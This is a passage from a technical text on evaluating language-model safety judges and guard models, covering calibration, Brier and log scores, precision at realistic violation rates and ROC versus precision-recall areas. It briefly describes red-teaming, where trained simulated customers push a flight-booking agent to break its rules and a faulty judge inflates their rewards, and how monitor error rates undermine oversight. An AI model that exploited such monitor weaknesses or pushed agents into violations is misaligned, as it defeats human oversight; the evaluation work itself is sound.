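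Lane notes that avoiding arbitrary choices is useful if regulators want to use calibration metrics, but that differences between good and bad models look small before scaling. A report on a judge should therefore give the range, its ratio to $\sigma$ and the scores it covers.

A team can also compute the cumulative measure for each group of outputs. *A CallM Judge is a Better Judge* takes the largest scaled range across all groups as its overall error. With many groups, the largest value will often exceed 2.5 by chance, so a team that checks fifty rules needs a higher limit than one that checks a single rule.

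## Scoring the judge with the Brier score and its parts

A constant score can pass every calibration check, so a team also needs a measure that rewards a judge for telling violations from compliant outputs. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, rewards this as well as accurate probabilities. With $s_i$ as the violation score of output $i$ and $y_i$ as its label, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, it is the mean squared difference

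$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. A violation scored 0.95 contributes a penalty of 0.0025, and a compliant output with the same score contributes 0.9025. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, instead add the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every value.

### Why honest probabilities score best

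Suppose an output breaks the rule with true probability $p$ and the judge reports $s$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-s)^2 + (1-p)s^2 = (s-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the judge, and the squared term is zero only if $s=p$, so the judge's expected penalty is lowest when it reports the true probability. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a lower expected penalty than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. The Brier score is strictly proper. For the flagged outputs in the worked example, half of which are violations, the expected penalty is 0.4525 for a score of 0.95 and 0.25 for a score of 0.50.

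Some reasonable-looking penalties fail this test, including the average absolute difference $|s-y|$. Prati and Johari show that under this penalty the best report is 0 whenever the true probability is below one half. The judge in the worked example has an average absolute difference of 0.0160, and replacing its scores with the exact violation rates would lower this only to 0.0143. Scoring every output 0 gives 0.0100, so a team that chose its judge by this measure would choose one that never warns about anything.

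Accuracy is a proper scoring rule but not a strictly proper one. It depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls, so scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

### Small scores and the skill score

The judge in the worked example has a Brier score of 0.00977, which is close to the perfect score of 0 but only slightly better than the 0.0099 it would get by giving every output a score of 0.01. Giving every output a score of 0 would get 0.0100. *Impact of class imbalance on chest x-ray classifiers* (Mosquera, Ferrer and colleagues, 2021) uses this last example to warn against reading the Brier score alone.

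A judge that always reports the violation rate $\pi$ has a Brier score of $\pi(1-\pi)$. This is 0.25 if half of the outputs are violations, 0.09 if 10% are, and about 0.0001 if one output in 10,000 is. When violations are that rare, almost any judge that gives mostly low scores has a tiny Brier score, because nearly all outputs comply and a low score on a compliant output adds almost nothing to the Brier score.

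The skill score measures the improvement over the constant judge:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

A skill of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the constant judge, and a negative value is worse than the constant judge. The judge in the worked example has a skill of only 1.4%, yet it catches half of the violations and half of its flags are right, which the constant judge can't match. Splitting the Brier score into parts explains why the skill is so low.

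### Murphy's decomposition

The meteorologist Allan Murphy published the standard decomposition in 1973. It starts by grouping outputs with the same score. Let group $k$ contain a share $w_k$ of the outputs, with score $s_k$ and observed violation rate $q_k$. By the same algebra as before, the average penalty within the group is $(s_k-q_k)^2 + q_k(1-q_k)$. The second term, averaged over the groups, equals the overall variance of the labels minus the variance of the groups' violation rates. Therefore

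$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\pi(1-\pi)}_{\text{uncertainty}} - \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(q_k-\pi)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\sum_k w_k(s_k-q_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}}.$$

Uncertainty is the constant judge's Brier score and depends only on the violation rate. Resolution measures how far the groups' violation rates spread around the overall rate, so it is higher when a judge separates risky outputs from harmless ones. Miscalibration is the weighted average of the squared gaps between each group's score and its violation rate. Many papers call this term reliability, which is confusing because a higher value is worse.

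| Violation score | Share of outputs | Observed violation rate | Resolution | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 95% | 0.002 | 0.000061 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3% | 0.05 | 0.000048 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 1% | 0.16 | 0.000225 | 0.000576 |
| 0.95 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.002401 | 0.002025 |
| All | 100% | 0.01 | 0.002735 | 0.002601 |

The Brier score is 0.0099 − 0.00273 + 0.00260, or 0.00977. The judge separates the outputs fairly well, but it states the wrong probabilities, and this miscalibration (0.00260) cancels 95% of the resolution (0.00273). For the outputs scored 0.40, miscalibration adds more to the score than resolution subtracts.

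The judge's ECE of 0.0069 did not reveal this. ECE and miscalibration are both small because the badly scored groups make up only 2% of the outputs. Those groups also supply nearly all of the resolution, where they have the same small weights, so the compliant majority doesn't dilute the ratio of miscalibration to resolution.

Exact recalibration replaces the scores with the observed violation rates, as in the previous section. This removes the miscalibration, lowers the Brier score to 0.00717, and raises the skill from 1.4% to 27.6%. These figures are the best case, because the new scores are tested on the same labels they were computed from.

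*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) shows that resolution equals the variance of the recalibrated scores. The recalibrated skill of 27.6% therefore equals the coefficient of discrimination in the previous section.

Resolution does not measure whether higher scores go with more violations. Prati and Johari point out that a classifier that gives every positive case a 0 and every negative case a 1 has the highest possible resolution and a miscalibration of 1. A team should look at the violation rates in each group before crediting a judge with high resolution.

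### The stratified Brier score

Wallace and Dahabreh, whose argument about rare classes came up earlier, proposed computing the Brier score separately for each true label. For a judge, the two parts are

$$\text{BS}^{+} = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-s)^2 \mid \text{violation}\right], \qquad \text{BS}^{-} = \mathbb{E}\left[s^2 \mid \text{compliant}\right],$$

and the ordinary score is $\pi\,\text{BS}^{+} + (1-\pi)\,\text{BS}^{-}$. In the worked example the parts are 0.383 and 0.0060. Only 1% of the weight goes to the larger number.

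Mosquera and colleagues give a practical reason to report both. They trained a neural network to detect up to 14 findings on chest x-rays, some of them very rare. Performance looked similar across the findings on the ordinary Brier score, but for the rare ones the score on positive cases was much worse than the overall score. They recommend using the sum of the two parts, called the balanced Brier score, to notice such problems.

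Like recall and the false-alarm rate, the pair doesn't change with the violation rate, as long as the judge's scores on violations and on compliant outputs keep the same distributions. Prati and Johari prove that a measure built from the violation rate and these two parts has this property only if it uses the parts alone. A team can therefore measure the pair on a benchmark enriched with violations and use it to calculate the ordinary Brier score at any other violation rate.

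| Violation rate | Brier score | Constant judge | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.195 | 0.25 | 22% |
| 1% | 0.00977 | 0.0099 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.0064 | 0.0010 | about −540% |

As violations become rarer, the raw Brier score improves but the skill score falls sharply, because the false-alarm rate among compliant outputs stays the same while there are fewer violations to catch. The skill score therefore helps readers interpret a small Brier score, but it doesn't make results from different violation rates comparable.

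The stratified score rewards inflated probabilities. In *Reviving Threshold-Moving*, Collell, Prelec and Patil (2016) note that the score for the rarer class falls to zero, the best possible value, if a model gives every case a probability of 1 of belonging to that class. They compared ways of training ensembles of decision trees on 36 data sets, in which the rarer class made up between 2% and 47% of cases. Methods that rebalanced the training data had better Brier scores on the rarer class, but plots of predicted against observed frequencies showed that they overestimated the probability of that class. The method that kept the natural proportions was well calibrated on 21 of the data sets.

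The worked example shows the same conflict. Exact recalibration improves the ordinary Brier score from 0.00977 to 0.00717, and the part for compliant outputs improves from 0.0060 to 0.0016. But recalibration also lowers the scores of true violations, which worsens the part for violations from 0.383 to 0.563. The balanced Brier score therefore rises from 0.389 to 0.564, making the recalibrated judge look worse than the original. It even looks worse than a judge that scores every output 0.5, which would have a balanced Brier score of 0.500.

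At a 1% violation rate, the balanced score counts each violation 99 times as heavily as each compliant output, so the wrong probabilities minimise it. For the four groups in the worked example, those probabilities are about 0.17, 0.84, 0.95 and 0.99, which would be correct if half of all outputs were violations. Prati and Johari themselves caution that staying constant across violation rates is a different property from being proper.

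The objection applies to the two parts and their unweighted sum, not to the ordinary Brier score, which still rewards true probabilities. The parts are therefore useful for converting results from one violation rate to another and for seeing whether errors come mainly from violations or from compliant outputs, but not for deciding which of two judges gives better probabilities. The x-ray results also need careful interpretation, because even a calibrated model will usually give lower probabilities to positive cases when a finding is rarer.

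### The logarithmic score

The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, or log loss, which is also strictly proper. It equals $-\ln s$ for a violation and $-\ln(1-s)$ for a compliant output. In the worked example, the judge's log loss is 0.0407 and the constant judge's is 0.0560, so the skill is 27%, about twenty times the skill under the Brier score.

The Brier and logarithmic scores penalize the same mistakes differently. Under the Brier score, the constant judge's penalty for each violation is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. A judge that scores a violation at 0.95 avoids nearly all of that penalty, but its penalty for each false alarm at 0.95 is 0.90. Because half of the flags are false alarms, the gains and losses almost cancel. Under the logarithmic score, the constant judge's penalty for a violation is 4.61, and scoring the violation at 0.95 reduces it by 4.55.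 The penalty for a false alarm at 0.95 is only 3.00, so the same 100 flags produce a large net gain.

The table shows how much each group adds to the total skill, in percentage points.

| Violation score | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.40 | −3.5 | 3.0 |
| 0.95 | 3.8 | 14.0 |
| All | 1.4 | 27.4 |

The logarithmic score also improves substantially when the judge scores most outputs at 0.002 instead of 0.01, while the Brier score barely changes.

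Every proper scoring rule has a similar decomposition. Under the logarithmic score, exact recalibration would lower the total from 0.0407 to 0.0310, giving a skill of 45%. Miscalibration therefore offsets 39% of the resolution, compared with 95% under the Brier score.

Dimitriadis and colleagues explain such disagreements through decision thresholds. Suppose a team acts on every output that scores above a threshold $\theta$. That threshold is right if a miss is $(1-\theta)/\theta$ times as bad as a false alarm. Every proper scoring rule is a weighted average of the resulting losses over all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score weights them in proportion to $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is largest near 0 and 1.

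In the worked example, the judge leads to lower loss than the constant at every threshold from 0.002 to 0.33. It does worse mainly between 0.50 and 0.95, where a team would act on flags scored 0.95 that are right only half the time. Thresholds that high make sense only if a false alarm is worse than a miss. For most safety rules the reverse is probably true, so the Brier skill of 1.4% understates how useful this judge would be.

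Jewson (2004), in *The problem with the Brier score*, goes further and argues that meteorologists should stop using it. He considers an event with a true probability of 10%. A forecast of 0 has a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 25% (0.1 compared with 0.1125), even though it rules out something that happens one time in ten. Serafini and colleagues generalise the point. If the true probability is below one half, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than any forecast more than twice as high as the truth. So for outputs that break a rule 1% of the time, a judge that reports 0 has a better expected score than one that reports 0.03. The Brier score is still proper, because 0.01 would beat both, but it can rank a judge that gives no warning above one that overestimates the risk.

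The logarithmic score responds to relative errors at low probabilities, which is why *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) describes it as better suited to rare events. But it has no upper limit, so a judge that gives a single violation a score of exactly 0 gets an infinite average logarithmic score. Dimitriadis and colleagues report a case from a solar flare forecasting contest, where the Korean Space Weather Agency's forecast had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin's (0.184 against 0.193) but an infinite logarithmic score.

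Extreme scores are common among language-model judges, so this is a serious problem. Suppose the judge in the worked example gave its lowest group a score of one in a million instead of 0.002. Its logarithmic skill would fall from 27% to 5%, and at one in 100 million it would be −11%. The Brier skill would barely change, from 1.4% to 1.3%. Teams often keep scores slightly above 0 and below 1 to avoid infinite penalties, but these limits can determine the result, so teams should report them. Reporting both skill scores is safer than choosing one, and a large difference between them is a reason to look at the individual groups.

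### Common misreadings

*On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models* (Hoessly, 2025) describes five mistakes researchers make with medical predictions. All of them could mislead a team evaluating a judge.

If some outputs have a real risk between 0 and 1, even the true probabilities get a positive Brier score, so a score of 0 doesn't mean that the probabilities are perfect. A judge scores 0 only if it always reports 0 or 1 and is always right. In practice, that suggests overfitting or an error, and a likely error is that the labels came from the judge's own verdicts.

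A lower score also doesn't show that a model is better when the data sets differ. In Hoessly's simulations, osteoporosis predictions that were 0.1 too high had a median score of 0.064, while perfect predictions of smoking had 0.168, because osteoporosis is rarer. This can happen even when the overall rates match. In two simulated populations where half of the cases had the outcome, predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 scored 0.179 in one, and perfect predictions scored 0.200 in the other, which had more cases with risks near 50%. Those cases are harder to predict.

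A low Brier score does not by itself show good calibration, though many people read it that way. Hoessly compared predictions that were 0.1 too high with predictions that were randomly 0.1 too high or too low. Both sets had a Brier score of 0.176, though only the first was wrong on average.

In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) calculate upper limits on the Brier scores of fine-tuned versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard. The limits hold with 95% confidence for new outputs from the same source as the labelled ones, and Lamb and colleagues present them as guarantees of accuracy and calibration. Miscalibration can't exceed the Brier score, so a low limit restricts it, but only weakly when violations are rare. The judge in the worked example would satisfy a limit of 0.01 even though it overstates the risk of its flagged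 outputs by 0.45.

The limits also depend on the number of bits needed to describe the change made by fine-tuning, divided by the number of labelled cases. For an 80-bit change and the 792 cases in the smallest benchmark, the formula gives about 0.08 even if the judge makes no errors. That is eight times the constant judge's score at a 1% violation rate. With the 300,000 cases in the largest benchmark, the amount added by this term is almost zero.

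The last two misreadings concern the constant's score, $\pi(1-\pi)$. A model can score close to it without being useless. Perfect predictions do so if every case has nearly the same risk, and the worked example does so because its miscalibration offsets most of its resolution. Good predictions can also score worse than the constant. In one simulation of 300 patients with true risks between 0 and 20%, predicting each patient's true risk scored worse than the constant in 6% of samples.

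### Estimating the parts from few violations

The worked example has four scores, each shared by at least 100 outputs. A real judge may give nearly every output a different score, which makes the decomposition uninformative. When each group contains only one output, every observed violation rate is 0 or 1. Resolution then equals uncertainty and miscalibration equals the whole Brier score, as Prati and Johari point out, however good or bad the judge is.

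Bins avoid this but change the result. Ten equal-width bins would merge the scores of 0.002 and 0.05. If the team replaces each score with its bin's average, the Brier score rises from 0.00977 to 0.00983 and the skill halves to 0.7%. Ten equal-count bins distort the result more because they mix the 200 badly scored outputs with 800 accurately scored ones, and measured miscalibration falls from 0.0026 to about 0.0005. The ECE doesn't change in this case, but the miscalibration measure falls because it squares the gaps, so a large gap on a few outputs counts for more than a small gap on many. Prati and Johari show that the parts add up exactly to the Brier score of the binned scores, but that the Brier score of the original scores can be higher or lower.

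Small groups also inflate both resolution and miscalibration. In a random sample of 1,000, only about 10 outputs have a score of 0.95. The expected squared gap for this group is then

$$0.45^2 + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{10} = 0.2025 + 0.025,$$

where the second term comes from chance variation in the observed rate. Over all four groups, expected miscalibration is 0.0030 instead of 0.0026, and resolution is too high by almost the same amount. The total Brier score is unaffected, because the errors cancel.

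*A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026) gives simple approximations, from the physicist Jochen Bröcker, for the estimation errors in the logarithmic version. With $K$ distinct scores and $N$ cases, the miscalibration estimate is too high by about $K/(2N)$ and the resolution estimate by about $(K-1)/(2N)$. A judge with hundreds of distinct scores needs many thousands of labels before these errors become negligible.

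A team can correct the Brier version by subtracting $\bar y_k(1-\bar y_k)/(n_k-1)$ from each group's squared gap, where $\bar y_k$ is the observed rate among its $n_k$ labelled outputs. The correction removes the average error but not the noise. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) derives approximate variances for the corrected and uncorrected parts and finds that the corrected parts vary more.

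Choosing which outputs to label helps more than any correction. The 200 outputs scored 0.40 or 0.95 account for all of the miscalibration and 96% of the resolution, so labelling them measures both well, even with only a rough estimate of the overall violation rate. The skill score, however, requires an accurate violation rate because it divides by $\pi(1-\pi)$. In a weighted sample, the squared errors need the same inverse-probability weights as the labels.

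Even a large sample can leave the skill score very uncertain. Serafini and colleagues recommend computing a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasts' scores and expressing no preference if the interval includes zero. If the 10,000 outputs in the worked example are a sample of future traffic, the approximate 95% interval for the Brier skill runs from −18% to 21%, so the team couldn't say whether the judge beats the constant. The interval for the logarithmic skill runs from 13% to 42%, clearly above zero.

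Dimitriadis and colleagues recommend **isotonic regression**, which needs no preset bins, for reliability diagrams and for the decomposition. The method assumes that the violation rate never falls as the judge's score rises. It sorts the outputs by score and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring one has the higher observed rate, until no such pair remains. The observed rates in the final groups are the fitted rates. The team then calculates three average Brier scores: one for the judge, one for the fitted rates and one for a constant equal to the overall violation rate. Miscalibration is the judge's Brier score minus that of the fitted rates, and resolution is the constant's Brier score minus that of the fitted rates. The same method works for the logarithmic score.

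In the worked example, the violation rates already rise with the scores, so isotonic regression gives the same parts as before. With thousands of distinct scores, it merges outputs into groups, which avoids the breakdown that occurs when each output is its own group.

The method still needs enough violations. Because it fits the rates to the same labels used for scoring, measured miscalibration can't be negative, and chance alone will usually make it positive for a calibrated judge. The method can also miss some errors. If outputs scored 0.6 really are riskier than outputs scored 0.8, it merges the two groups, and Prati and Johari show that merging can lower both measured miscalibration and resolution.

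## Reading precision and recall at the real violation rate

A team that acts on the judge's verdicts needs to know how many violations it will catch and how many of its flags will be right. Precision, unlike recall, depends on the violation rate. With recall $r$, false-alarm rate $f$ and violation rate $\pi$, correct flags make up a share $r\pi$ of all outputs and false alarms a share $f(1-\pi)$, so

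$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The same relation is easier to use as a ratio:

$$\frac{\text{correct flags}}{\text{false alarms}} = \frac{r}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The judge in the worked example has a recall of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 50/9,900, so $r/f$ is 99. At a 1% violation rate, it raises one false alarm per correct flag, which is a precision of 50%. Its precision would be 99% on a benchmark where half the outputs broke the rule, and 9% if only one output in 1,000 did. The Qwen3Guard model whose flags were right 74% of the time on a balanced test would have a precision of about 3% at a 1% violation rate. OpenAI's example of screening for a rare disease uses the same arithmetic.

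Some evaluations now make this conversion. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, restates each monitor's precision at an assumed base rate of 8%. A monitor counts as informative if it misses at most 25% of cases and has a precision of at least 70% at that rate. By the formula, a monitor that just meets both limits has a false-alarm rate of 2.8%, and its precision would fall to 21% at a violation rate of 1%. The choice of 8% therefore matters a great deal. *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that this figure is the rate of malicious user queries, used as a proxy for the rate of bad model behaviour.

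The conversion also needs an accurate false-alarm rate, which takes many compliant cases to measure. Lek and colleagues ran their LLaDA-Guard on 339 harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a model, and it raised no false alarms. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.9%. At a 1% violation rate, a judge with a 0.9% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 53%, even if it caught every violation. Ordinary text is probably easier to classify than these prompts, but a team would need thousands of compliant cases to show it.

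### Two curves from the same scores

Lowering the threshold catches more violations and raises more false alarms. The worked example has four possible results, apart from flagging nothing.

| Scores flagged | Outputs flagged | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.005 |
| 0.40 and above | 200 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.014 |
| 0.05 and above | 500 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.042 |
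| All | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.000 |

Here the precision-recall curve starts at 0.50 for both measures, and precision falls steadily as recall rises. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate. It climbs almost vertically to a recall of 0.81 at a false-alarm rate of only 4%, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner.

Each curve has a common one-number summary. Average precision, the usual estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve, weights each precision by the recall gained at that step:

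$$0.50\times0.50 + 0.16\times0.33 + 0.15\times0.16 + 0.19\times0.01 \approx 0.33.$$

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen violation has a higher score than a randomly chosen compliant output, with ties counting half. In the worked example it is 0.89.

The average precision looks poor and the ROC area looks good because they divide the same false alarms by different totals. Flagging every score of 0.05 and above produces 419 false alarms, which are 4% of the compliant outputs but 84% of the flags. The baselines also differ. A judge that scored outputs at random would have a ROC area of 0.5 and an average precision of about 0.01, the violation rate, so an average precision of 0.33 is about 33 times the baseline.

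If the judge treats violating and compliant outputs the same way at every violation rate, only the ROC area stays fixed.

| Violation rate | Precision at threshold 0.5 | Average precision | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| 0.1% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

An average precision from a benchmark therefore means little without the benchmark's violation rate.

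### Good ranking with bad probabilities

Both curves depend only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the area under each curve unchanged, but doctors following the model would then advise against advanced surgery even for women at extremely high risk.

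Exact recalibration of the worked example also leaves both curves unchanged, but it changes the verdicts unless the team adjusts its threshold to match the new scores. The highest score is now 0.50, so a team that kept its old threshold would flag nothing, and recall would fall from 50% to zero.

Lek and colleagues' September 2026 comparison of guard models shows how far ranking and calibration can diverge. The table gives averages over their benchmarks for four of the thirteen models. The calibration columns include one extra benchmark, which contains only harmless prompts.

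| Model | Precision-recall area | F1 at threshold 0.5 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.138 | 0.113 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.109 | 0.104 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.088 | 0.085 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.095 | 0.098 |

Qwen3Guard ranks outputs best of the thirteen judges, but its probabilities are worse than those of Llama Guard 3, which ranks outputs much less well. This difference matters in practice at a fixed threshold. On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard has a larger area than LLaDA-Guard (0.90 compared with 0.85) but a lower F1 (0.69 compared with 0.78). An area of 0.90 is possible only if some other threshold gives Qwen3Guard a higher F1, so the standard threshold doesn't make full use of its scores.

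The smallest ShieldGemma model is a more extreme case. On SafeRLHF, a set of AI responses, its area is 0.91 but its F1 is only 0.26, because it gives few harmful responses a score above 0.5. A team needs both numbers to see that the model judges poorly at this threshold but may do well at a different one.

### The dispute over the precision-recall area

Many researchers prefer the precision-recall area to the ROC area when positive cases are rare. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) gives the usual objection to the ROC area, that even at a low false-alarm rate, false alarms can make up much of what a model flags. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) adds that the precision-recall area is highly sensitive to absolute error counts, which the ROC area does not reflect. *VAE-Inf* (2026) calls the precision-recall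 area more informative when positives are rare, citing a 2015 paper by Takaya Saito and Marc Rehmsmeier.

The worked example supports the objection. Suppose an improved judge gave 25 of the 50 false alarms a score of 0.002 instead of 0.95. Precision at the top would rise from 50% to 67%, which reviewers would notice. Average precision would rise from 0.33 to 0.42, but the ROC area would rise only from 0.894 to 0.896.

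McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that rarity is nevertheless the wrong reason to choose the precision-recall area. They take the score $t$ of each violation in turn as the threshold. Let $f(t)$ be the false-alarm rate at that threshold and $g(t)$ the share of all outputs it flags. Averaging over the violations gives

$$\text{ROC area} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[f(t)\right], \qquad \text{precision-recall area} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f(t)}{g(t)}\right].$$

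Apart from the fixed factor $1-\pi$, the only difference is that the precision-recall area divides the false-alarm rate by $g(t)$, the share of outputs flagged at threshold $t$. In the worked example, the four thresholds flag 1%, 2%, 5% and 100% of outputs, so this division multiplies the false-alarm rate by 100 at the highest score and by 1 at the lowest.

Their next theorem shows how this affects individual mistakes. A mistake here is a compliant output ranked immediately above a violation, and correcting it means swapping the two. Every correction raises the ROC area by the same amount, but corrections nearer the top raise the precision-recall area more. With 100 violations among 10,000 outputs, swapping ranks 1 and 2 raises average precision by 0.005. Swapping ranks 999 and 1,000, with 80 violations ranked higher, raises it by less than a millionth. Each swap raises the ROC area by about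 a millionth.

The choice therefore depends on which mistakes matter. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are much worse than misses, as when chemists pick a few candidate molecules for expensive tests. They recommend the ROC area when misses are serious, because the positive cases a model misses are the ones with low scores. By that advice, most safety teams should use the ROC area.

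That recommendation is too simple for very rare violations. In the worked example, 93% of the ROC area's shortfall from 1 comes from the 19 violations in the lowest group. Suppose a new judge placed all 19 in the riskier half of that group. The ROC area would rise from 0.89 to 0.94, but catching those violations would mean flagging 5,250 outputs, more than half of all traffic. Average precision would rise by only 0.002. The ROC area can rise because of improvements that no team could use, and the precision-recall area can barely change when a judge gets better at finding missed violations. Precision and recall at the few thresholds a team would consider are more useful than either area.

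McDermott and colleagues also object to precision-recall area as unfair. Suppose there are two groups of cases and the model is perfectly calibrated on the group where positive cases are rarer. As the rate in that group approaches zero, the correction that most improves precision-recall area is almost certainly in the other group. In a simulation with rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly tried random changes to the ranking and kept the best one. Choosing by precision-recall area made the ranking worse for the 1% group, while choosing by ROC area improved both groups together.

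For safety judges, the groups could be languages or types of user. A team that tunes its judge on pooled traffic might improve it mainly for groups where violations are already common. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four common fairness data sets, the effect grew with the difference between the groups' rates, but the results were mixed where the rates were similar. The theorem also requires perfect calibration in one group, which many judges lack.

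McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers automatically, supplemented this with a manual search, and found 424 papers that called the area under the precision-recall curve better than the ROC area for unbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The paper cited most often recommends looking at the precision-recall curve to see the available trade-offs, not choosing models by the area under it. Van Calster and colleagues also reject the claim that the ROC area is misleading for rare outcomes, but add that no value of it shows that a model is useful.

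### Balanced accuracy

Collot and colleagues proposed a different measure in December 2025 for teams that use a judge to compare AI systems. By the earlier formula for a measured violation rate, two systems whose true rates differ by $\Delta x$ have measured rates that differ by

$$\Delta y = (r-f)\,\Delta x.$$

The factor $r-f$ is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. A judge with a J of 0.5 halves every difference. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of compliant outputs the judge passes, equals $(1+J)/2$, so it ranks judges in the same order as J. Unlike precision or F1, it doesn't change with the violation rate of the labelled set.

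Collot and colleagues give an example with 1,000 labelled cases, 83 of them violations. Judge B scores higher on F1 and ordinary accuracy, but judge A, which they consider better, scores higher on balanced accuracy. The last two rows show the same error rates applied to traffic with a 1% violation rate.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 76% | 57% |
| False-alarm rate | 14.5% | 7.5% |
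| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Precision in the labelled set | 32% | 41% |
| Precision at a 1% violation rate | 5% | 7% |
| False alarms per 10,000 outputs | 1,436 | 745 |

At that rate, judge A catches 19 more violations per 10,000 outputs and raises 691 more false alarms, about 36 for each extra violation. Balanced accuracy does not show this tradeoff. Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy at a 1% violation rate treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, even if the team disagrees. Van Calster and colleagues make the same objection to setting a threshold by maximising Youden's J, which implicitly assumes that the best threshold is the prevalence. In the worked example, a threshold equal to the prevalence would flag 500 outputs with a precision of 16%.

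Collot and colleagues acknowledge that a judge with higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision. Their argument concerns comparing systems, not blocking outputs, but it is incomplete even for that purpose, because false alarms add noise as well as shrinking the measured differences between systems. The sampling noise in a measured violation rate $y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{y(1-y)}$. When the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 15% with judge A and 8% with judge B. Judge A would then need about 11% more outputs than judge B to detect the same small difference between systems. When the true rate is 8.3%, judge A would need slightly fewer.

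In their simulation of 100,000 scenarios, balanced accuracy identified the best of three judges 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1 and 68% for accuracy. The simulated systems broke the rule between 1% and 50% of the time, and the judges' recall and false-alarm rates could be anything from 0 to 1. The result therefore gives little evidence about which metric works best for comparing fairly accurate judges on systems that rarely break a rule.

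### A policy judge whose flags were mostly wrong

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, trained language models to pose as customers and find ways to make a flight-booking agent break its rules. Programmed checks covered 16 of the 20 rules, and a language-model judge covered the other four during training. When the judge assessed 50 conversations repeatedly, more than 90% of its labels agreed.

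Two of the researchers then labelled 208 cases under these four rules. They disagreed on one, which left 207 to compare with the judge.

| | Humans: violation | Humans: no violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged | 38 | 121 |
| Judge passed | 4 | 44 |

The judge's recall was 90% (95% interval 78% to 96%), but its precision was only 24% (95% interval 18% to 31%). Flagging all 207 cases would have given a precision of 20%. The judge flagged 73% of the compliant cases, so a flag was very weak evidence of a violation. If only 1% of cases were violations and the judge's error rates stayed the same, about 1.2% of its flags would be correct.

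Precision also varied widely between rules. It was 65% for a rule about mentioning premium options, 18% for one about keeping internal pricing secret and 12% for one about suggesting round trips. None of the judge's flags were correct for a rule the researchers rated critical, which required the agent to get confirmation before changing a booking.

These errors affected training because the simulated customers were rewarded for finding violations. With one training method, the judge's flags for missing confirmation rose from 133 to 302, and a programmed check confirmed none of them. When the researchers rescored all the results with programmed checks, the share of rules that their best simulated customers got the agent to break fell from 60% to 55%, and the ranking of methods did not change.

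### Setting the threshold from costs

Whether a precision of 24% is acceptable depends on how bad a miss is. Suppose one miss costs as much as $\lambda$ false alarms, and a calibrated judge gives an output a score of $s$. Passing the output has an expected cost of $\lambda s$, and flagging it has an expected cost of $1-s$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$s > \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) state the same rule as a theorem in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. The theorem doesn't include the violation rate because a calibrated score already accounts for it.

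Someone still has to choose $\lambda$. For the ovarian cancer model, a common threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour. In Van Calster and colleagues' example, clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5% to 40% plausible, which correspond to $\lambda$ values from 19 down to 1.5. A safety team could ask its reviewers how many false alarms they would accept to catch one more violation.

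The table gives the total cost of each policy in the worked example, measured in false alarms.

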